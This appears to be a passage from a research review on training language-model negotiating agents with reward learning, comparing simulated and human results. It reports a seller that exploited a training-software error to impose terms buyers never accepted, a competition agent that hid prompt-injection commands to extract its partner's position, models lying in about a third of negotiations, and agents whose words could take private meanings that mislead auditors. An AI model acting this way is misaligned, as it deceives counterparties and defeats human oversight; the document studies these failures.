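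Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two fixed buyers, the OpenAI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They tested them against another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and a model from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5. A deal scored from 0 to 1 according to its value to the seller, and no deal scored −0.3. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model. They trained each size of seller at a low rate and again at three times that rate, and also trained the smallest at ten times the low rate.

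In the run at ten times the rate, the seller leaked code into 91.6% of the messages that the buyer read, usually a stray bracket. More than half of the seller's turns began with "I appreciate", compared with 16% before training. It also copied unfilled blanks from its instructions into its messages. In games that ended without a deal, it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns.

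The scores in the table are for the smallest seller. The figures for each buyer can be calculated from the overall scores and the differences that Tabacof and Joglekar report.

| Training | Score against GPT-5.6-Terra | Score against Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.40 | 93.9% |
| Low rate | 0.46 | 0.38 | 90.9% |
| Three times the rate | 0.48 | 0.44 | 94.8% |
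| Ten times the rate | 0.56 | 0.39 | 87.6% |

Training at ten times the rate raised the seller's score by 0.112 against the OpenAI buyer. Against Claude, the score fell by 0.012, a drop small enough to be chance. The average gain across both was 0.050, compared with 0.037 at three times the rate, so the average alone would favor the faster run. Scores on validation games during training were even more misleading, at 0.62 for the faster run and 0.41 for the slower one.

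The seller had also learned to exploit an error in the training software. When it accepted an offer, it could attach new terms, and the software applied them before closing the deal. For example, if a buyer offered $40,000, the seller could accept and attach a price of $45,000, and the deal would close at $45,000 without the buyer's agreement. The test software ignored such additions. The untrained sellers and those trained at the low rate attached terms to at most 5% of the acceptances that closed their deals, but the seller from the faulty run did so in 56%. Its high validation score may therefore have come partly from this error and partly from buyers that tolerated stubbornness.

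This run showed both failures that negotiation training can produce: the stray code was a deterioration in language, and the refusal to concede was a degenerate tactic. All the runs had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, which prevented neither failure. The measured divergence from the starting model didn't identify the bad run either. It was 0.313 in this run and 0.437 in the largest seller at three times the rate, which behaved much better, so a large divergence may reflect improvement.

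The other eight runs had no comparable problems. At three times the rate, the smallest seller reached agreement slightly more often than before training, scored higher against both buyers, and had almost no errors in its code. The gap between its scores with the two buyers also narrowed. The same model, buyers and reward could therefore produce a sound negotiator, and the size of the updates appears to explain the different outcome.

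The larger sellers improved more. At three times the rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller's score rose from 0.525 to 0.601 and the 31-billion-parameter seller's from 0.542 to 0.623. The largest seller reached a deal in every test game and did about equally well against the two buyers. It named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of games, up from 26% before training. Those opening terms would have been worth 0.757 to the seller on average if the buyers had accepted them unchanged. The final deals were worth about 0.135 less, so the seller opened high and then conceded.

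About half of this faster-trained seller's gain came at the buyer's expense. The rest came from better trades across the terms, where each side gave up what mattered less to it, leaving more value for the two to divide. At the low learning rate, almost all of the largest seller's gain came at the buyer's expense.

These good results have limits. The largest seller at the higher rate began 30% of its turns with the same three words, about twice as often as its low-rate counterpart. On used-car sales, which Tabacof and Joglekar kept out of training, only two of the eight better-behaved runs showed a gain clearly greater than chance. The researchers also trained each combination of size and rate only once, so another run at ten times the rate might not fail in the same way.

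Liu, Chen and three other researchers returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Strategic bargaining in multi-buyer markets*, which trained a 30-billion-parameter model in a market with several buyers. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, the study concluded that reward training improved results more than using a larger model did, but it trained only one size of model and compared it with larger untrained ones. In Tabacof and Joglekar's own experiments, the smallest seller scored 0.460 after its best-behaved run, below the untrained 12-billion-parameter seller's 0.525.

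### Changing the partners and the penalties

One remedy is to train against several partners, so that a tactic has to work on more than one of them, but its success depends on how often each partner appears. In the demand game, demanding 8 points earns more on average than a safe 5 whenever more than 62.5% of the training games are against partners that accept 2. If an easy partner supplies 80% of the games and all the others refuse, demanding 8 still averages 6.4 points, so adding a few tougher partners would not remove the tactic.

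The agent could also learn to tell its partners apart, demanding 8 from those that give in and 5 from the rest. It would then do well against all its training partners, but its behaviour with a new partner would depend on which of them the new one resembled.

There is little direct evidence that training with varied partners helps. Bergemann and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. Tabacof and Joglekar's faulty seller trained against two buyers, but this was evidently not enough variety, since both buyers came from the same company and the seller played 80% of its games against the weaker one. The best evidence comes from outside bargaining, where adding a single frozen teammate stopped the Among Us crewmates from falling silent. None of these bargaining studies trained the same agent with one partner and then with many, a comparison that would settle whether variety helps.

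Testing an agent against a model from another family can reveal a degenerate tactic, though it doesn't prevent one. Tabacof and Joglekar's faulty run would have looked excellent if Terra had been the only test buyer. Bergemann and colleagues' test was weaker than it seems, because GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4 was stronger, since the buyer had trained against a Qwen model from Alibaba. With only one model from each family, however, a difference in results may be due to the particular model rather than its family. And if a developer uses the held-out model to choose among training runs, that model is no longer held out, so the chosen agent needs a new partner for its final test.

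Developers can also penalise bad deals. Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a full point for any offer above its budget. Such offers fell from 10.4% of games to 0.1% against the training seller, and from 32.4% to none against GPT-5.4. Bergemann and colleagues used no such penalty. When no profitable deal was possible, their 8-billion-parameter seller made irrational deals with o3-mini in 4% of games before training, 0.25% after imitation training and 6.5% after reward training. The contrast suggests that the penalty helps, but the studies used different models and roles, and Bergemann and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter seller stayed at or below 0.25% without a penalty.

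The effect of a penalty for ending without a deal depends on the training partner. Suppose both agents in the demand game lose 3 points, instead of scoring zero, when they fail to agree. Demanding 8 then beats a safe 5 only if the partner accepts at least 73% of the time, so an agent that trains with partners who refuse will become more cautious. But if two copies are learning together, the second speaker also loses 3 points by refusing, so it has even more reason to accept 2.

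## Whether the training carries over to negotiation with people

Developers use language anchors so that an agent can practise against a machine and then bargain with people. The plan rests on four premises:

1. The agent's messages stay readable.
2. Its words keep their ordinary meaning.
3. The practice partner reacts to offers as people do.
4. The score captures what negotiators want.

A language anchor mainly keeps an agent's messages readable, and it preserves their meaning only if it accounts for what the words refer to. It does little to make the training partner realistic or the score appropriate. An agent with perfect English can still learn from a partner that gives in too easily, or earn points for outcomes its owner doesn't much care about.

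### Scores in simulation and with people

Lewis and colleagues (2017) and Liao and colleagues (2024) both tested their Deal or No Deal agents with people and in simulation. In simulation, the 2017 agents negotiated with the frozen imitation model, and the 2024 agents negotiated with copies of themselves. All the scores below count failed negotiations as zero, and scores in the cooperative game are the sum of both players' points.

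| Agent | Score in simulation | Agreement rate in simulation | Score with people | Agreement rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| 2017, reward training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| 2017, imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| 2017, reward training with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |
| 2024, original game, before self-play | 0.4 | 6.8% | 0.8 | 13.3% |
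| 2024, original game, after self-play | 5.8 | 96.4% | 4.9 | 76.5% |
| 2024, cooperative game, before self-play | 0.7 | 6.8% | 4.6 | 32.7% |
| 2024, cooperative game, after self-play | 12.1 | 91.0% | 11.6 | 64.0% |

In 2017, reward training raised the agent's overall score against the imitation model by 1.7 points but lowered its score with people by 0.4. Much of the difference came from completed deals, where the agent's average rose from 6.2 to 7.9 points against the imitation model but only from 6.2 to 6.4 with people. The trained agent's tougher bargaining also lowered its agreement rate with people by nine percentage points.

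With rollouts added, the reward-trained agent outscored its human partners by an average of 4.6 points to 4.2, but only 57.2% of its games ended in agreement. Its average was slightly below the 4.7 that the imitation model earned with people. It finished ahead of its partners because their average fell further, from 5.8 against the imitation model to 4.2. Lewis and colleagues write that their reward-trained agents outperformed the imitation model in negotiations with people. This is true of the agents' margin over their partners and their score in completed deals, but not of their average over all games. The imitation model with rollouts, which had no reward training, had the highest average with people, at 5.2.

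The 2024 results look much better. In the original game, GPT-3.5's score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and in the cooperative game it rose from 4.6 to 11.6. (The 11.6 is a peak that the model reached before its tenth round. It can't come from the same games as the 64% agreement rate, because the average deal would then be worth about 18 points, and even perfect play averages only 15.)

Nearly all the gain in the original game came from reaching agreement more often. Dividing each score by its agreement rate gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues confirmed this by correlating the number of training rounds with the model's score in games with people. The correlation was 0.29 over all games and −0.04 over games that ended in a deal. In self-play games that ended in a deal, it was 0.34, so whatever the model learned about getting better deals from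 its copy did not help it with people. Only 49% of its games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

### Readable messages

The agents published in 2017 wrote readable English. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to notice that their partners were machines.

GPT-3.5's output also stayed readable in 2024, without any human bargaining data. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this, however, since the Among Us crewmates produced random text.

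A message also has to be short enough for people to read. In the cooperative game, the model's conversations became much longer during self-play. A copy of the model processes every word of a long message, but Liao and colleagues saw that people sometimes didn't read to the end and then entered divisions that didn't match. This may partly explain why the agreement rate was 91.0% in self-play and 64.0% with people. The researchers attribute such failures partly to human error and partly to the model's inefficient writing. Grammar checks would miss the problem, but a developer could deduct a small amount from the reward for each word.

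### Ordinary meanings

Deal or No Deal is a fairly good test of whether item names have kept their meanings, because a person and an agent must separately enter matching divisions of the items. GPT-3.5's agreement rate with people rose from 13.3% to 76.5% in the original game, whereas it would have failed in most games with them if it had swapped the meanings of "hats" and "balls" during training. The 2017 imitation model, which learned from thousands of human dialogues, reached the same 76.5% rate.

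In the zero-sum version, by contrast, the copies had learned to enter each other's shares, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues therefore tested this version against GPT-4 instead of running the full human experiment.

The 95% figure may overstate the effect of the reversed entries. In a zero-sum game, one player loses points in any unequal deal and would do better to refuse it, so some of the people may have understood the offers and turned them down. But reversed entries would have made the game fail even with a willing partner, and testing the model against a copy of itself could not have revealed them. Liao and colleagues conclude that self-play is reliable only if the starting model already succeeds fairly often in the intended way, since otherwise the few successes it learns from may be accidents.

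### A partner that reacts as people do

In the 2017 tests, a deal worth even 1 point was better than no deal, so a player interested only in points would eventually have accepted almost any offer. But people often refused. Lewis and colleagues explain that people preferred scoring zero to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and that the simulated partner did not capture this preference.

The imitation model could learn how people respond only to situations that occurred in the human dialogues it was trained on. People normally make some concessions when they bargain, so those dialogues probably contained few examples of someone facing the same demand for the fifth time. This may be why the model missed such a common reaction. Reward training then led the agent into conversations with repeated demands, where the imitation model's predictions were least reliable. Keeping the agent's English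 close to human English would not have corrected those predictions.

The payment scheme may also have contributed to the refusals. For the original dialogues, Lewis and colleagues paid a fixed amount per game and a bonus only for a perfect score. If they paid people in the tests the same way, those people lost no money by refusing a poor offer. Liao and colleagues criticise this scheme for encouraging people to finish quickly, and they paid 20 cents per point in their own tests of the original game. However, impatience alone does not explain the refusals, because players could not declare that there was no deal until after ten turns, which gave a person in a hurry a reason to accept.

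Some of the failures to agree may have come from misunderstandings. When the agent opened a counter-offer with "Deal", a person who took the word literally could have entered the wrong division, and the game would have counted as a failure. Lewis and colleagues do not report how many failures were refusals and how many were mismatched entries.

An agent can also do better with people than with a copy of itself. Before training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.7 with its copy in the cooperative game but 4.6 with people, who helped it by suggesting which objects to propose. Two confused copies made each other's mistakes worse. A low self-play score can therefore underestimate how well an agent will do with a helpful person.

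A developer could replace the 2017 imitation model with a modern language model, which has been trained on text about far more kinds of human behaviour. But language models don't bargain quite the way people do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which groups of models and groups of people achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that their partners usually accepted, while the people conceded less and had more proposals refused. An agent that practised with such models would have few chances to learn how to recover from a refusal.

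*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports another difference between understanding a partner and bargaining well. Two copies of a language model, prompted but not trained to negotiate, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. In some games, one or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller who knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should offer it in return for a higher price.

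The informed sellers correctly identified the buyers' priorities in their private reasoning, often early, but they tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, giving the seller this information raised the buyer's average result from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. The share of games without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers gave up theirs, so the sellers were not paid for these concessions.

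The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. When both models had to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer, the deals were no more efficient, and the share of games without a deal rose from 13% to 20% among informed models.

An agent trained against such a seller could learn to demand free extras and to open with an extreme price. Opening offers also influence people, so the extreme price might still work on them to some extent, but a competent salesperson would charge for the extras. However, reward training may teach the skill that these untrained models lacked, as it did for Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller.

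A competition organised by researchers at MIT produced a more obvious example of a tactic suited only to machines. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. The organisers ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a lease and a job. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other model reveal its bargaining position. A person would have read such a command as a strange sentence. Once it had the other model's position, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever its partner offered less than that.

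### What the score leaves out

The agent that used prompt injection also shows that a score based only on an agent's own gains can be misleading. After each negotiation, the organisers had the agents rate their satisfaction with it, using a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. The prompt-injection agent ranked in the bottom 4% for its partners' satisfaction. The overall winner instructed its model to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to protect its plans from the other side. It ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed and in the top 3% for its partners' satisfaction, so an agent can claim a large share of the value and still leave its partners satisfied.

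Vaccaro and colleagues also rated the instructions for warmth. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each. In negotiations over several issues, they still earned more points overall because they failed to reach a deal less often. Reward training had the reverse effect on the 2017 agents, which reached fewer deals but claimed more value in each.

A separate part of the competition tested whether people judge agents in the same way. By the time of the report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. The correlation between human and machine satisfaction ratings was 0.54, so the machine ratings accounted for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the human ones. This makes machine ratings useful for rough screening, but not a replacement for human ratings. There were also too few human negotiations to rank the agents. The researchers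 estimate that they need at least 100 per agent, and with roughly 200 agents they had about eight for each.

Satisfaction matters more when the same parties expect to bargain again. Suppose a partner keeps returning until a negotiation fails, then leaves for good, and the 2017 agents had the same success rates each time. The reward-trained agent with rollouts would complete an average of 0.572/0.428, or about 1.3, deals before losing the partner. At 8.0 points per deal, it would earn about 11 points. The imitation model would complete an average of 0.765/0.235, or about 3.3, deals at 6.2 points each and earn about 20. The two agents had almost the same average score in a single game, but the stubborn reward-trained agent would earn about half as much from repeated bargaining.

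Researchers have little direct evidence on this. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters and left repeated ones to future work. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied repeated negotiations, but only among language models. In one set of runs, the models agreed 47.0% of the time with no trust mechanism and 53.0% in one of the trust conditions, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Results from models alone can't show whether a person would come back after negotiating with a stubborn agent.

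Even a buyer who will never meet the seller again may care about more than the price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets with features such as monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with bad reputations. They also tried to measure what people consider a good result for the buyer. Their measure, MERIT, is

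M = 1.01 (W − P)/(W − C) + 0.88 (F − P)/(F − C) + 1.10 A

P is the final price, W is the most the buyer would pay, C is the seller's cost and F is the seller's first price. A measures how similar the item bought is to the one the buyer wanted. The researchers set the three weights by showing 180 people pairs of negotiations written by language models and asking which was better.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and bargains the price down from $550 to $450. The first two fractions are 0.50 and 0.67. If the buyer gets exactly the camera it wanted, A is 1 and M is about 2.20. Suppose the seller then offers a slightly different camera with the same cost, for which A is 0.9. By this measure, the buyer should take the substitute only if it is at least about $7 cheaper. A score based on profit would be higher with the substitute at any lower price.

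MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit did. Given a negotiation that people preferred and one they rejected, MERIT would rank the preferred one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for profit. MERIT had an advantage because its weights were fitted to human choices, so the fairest test would use choices left out of the fitting. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on the negotiations people preferred. When several products were on offer, the share of games ending in a deal rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. With only one product, the share barely changed, possibly because human preferences are most informative when the buyer has to weigh price against something else.

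People in this study only judged negotiations as observers, and the fine-tuned model bargained with another language model. MERIT also leaves out the seller's satisfaction, so an agent could raise its score while making sellers reluctant to deal with it again.

Users may also want control over the negotiation itself. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from a language model. In one game the model suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third it could act for the player. The largest share of people (44%) preferred the version that made suggestions, and only 19% preferred the one that could act for them. Yet only the groups that could delegate gained significantly more in total than groups without help. When people kept control, they often changed or ignored the model's suggestions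 and went back to more cautious trades.

People may have wanted something the score didn't measure, such as control or a trade that felt fair, or they may have misjudged what was good for them. The second interpretation has some support here because the experimenters had fixed the value of every chip. Outside the laboratory, negotiators don't have a complete list of values, and a person who overrides the agent may know something that the score leaves out.

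### Whether human data are necessary

Lewis and colleagues argued that training should keep returning to human examples. Bakhtin and colleagues took a similar position with Cicero, for both its moves and its messages. Oh and colleagues argue for a different kind of human data, human preferences between finished negotiations.

Liao and colleagues argue that a pretrained model doesn't need human examples of the particular task to keep its language understandable. Liu and colleagues trained the Amazon buyer without human demonstrations or preference ratings, using a reward that software can calculate. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), one reason to avoid human ratings is that raters tend to favour agreeable language over sound strategy. A negotiator trained to please them might concede too much.

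The best direct comparison comes from Liao and colleagues, who also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example games before self-play. After training on 300 human games, the model scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. With games written by GPT-4 instead, it started at 4.2, reached 5.8 after two rounds, then fell to 3.6 after the third. Without any example games, it had reached 4.9. The human games therefore gave the model a higher starting score, but the GPT-4 games led to about the same peak. The sharp fall in the third round is a reason to give little weight to small differences between these scores.

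Tests with stronger models also favour the second position, at least on language. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students on negotiation courses at an American business school bargained with language models that had instructions but no special training in negotiation. Of the 89 sessions over the price of a property, 92.1% ended in a deal, as did 92.7% of the 55 over a job offer. The researchers conclude that GPT-5, the leading model they tested, matched or exceeded the students. Before the job negotiation, the students had been taught the kind of trading across issues that it required.

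The high agreement rates show that a modern model can make itself understood to people and close deals without being trained on examples of the task. They don't show that self-play would improve its negotiating, because none of these models had been trained that way. The same study found lying rates during negotiation of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2. A model that closes a deal by lying may earn a good score while damaging its owner's reputation.

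Much of the disagreement stems from different premises. Evidence that models can do without task-specific human data comes mainly from tests of whether people understand them. The case for human data is stronger for learning how people react and what they want. Software can check that a price is within the budget, but not whether a person would have walked away from the offer. The objection to human ratings doesn't apply here, because a developer can record whether people accept an offer without asking them to rate the agent's manners. Liao and colleagues themselves expect that self-play outside games will need models trained to evaluate results, since real negotiations have no scoring rule. Those models would need data on what counts as a good result.

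### When both negotiators are machines

Some negotiations may involve no people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using automated negotiation with suppliers in 2022, and that language models have since negotiated legal contracts with each other. When agents negotiate with each other, the practice partner used in training needs to resemble other companies' agents more than it needs to resemble people.

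Readable messages are less important for reaching a deal when both negotiators are agents. Two copies of the same developer's agent could negotiate in a private code and record the terms in a structured field. Agents from different developers still need a common language, and English is convenient because both can already use it.

The companies that have to honour the contract also need to know what their agents said. A readable record lets them check whether an agent revealed its spending limit, made a promise that the contract omits or hid commands in its messages. To explain why informed sellers did badly, Cosentino and colleagues had to read the models' reasoning and compare it with each offer. The final contracts alone would have shown only that the information helped buyers more than sellers.

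When people audit the agents' negotiations, English with a private meaning is more dangerous than obvious gibberish. An auditor who finds pages of "to me to me to me" knows that something has gone wrong. But if two agents have learned that "final offer" means "I will make one more concession", the record looks normal and the auditor has no reason to investigate.
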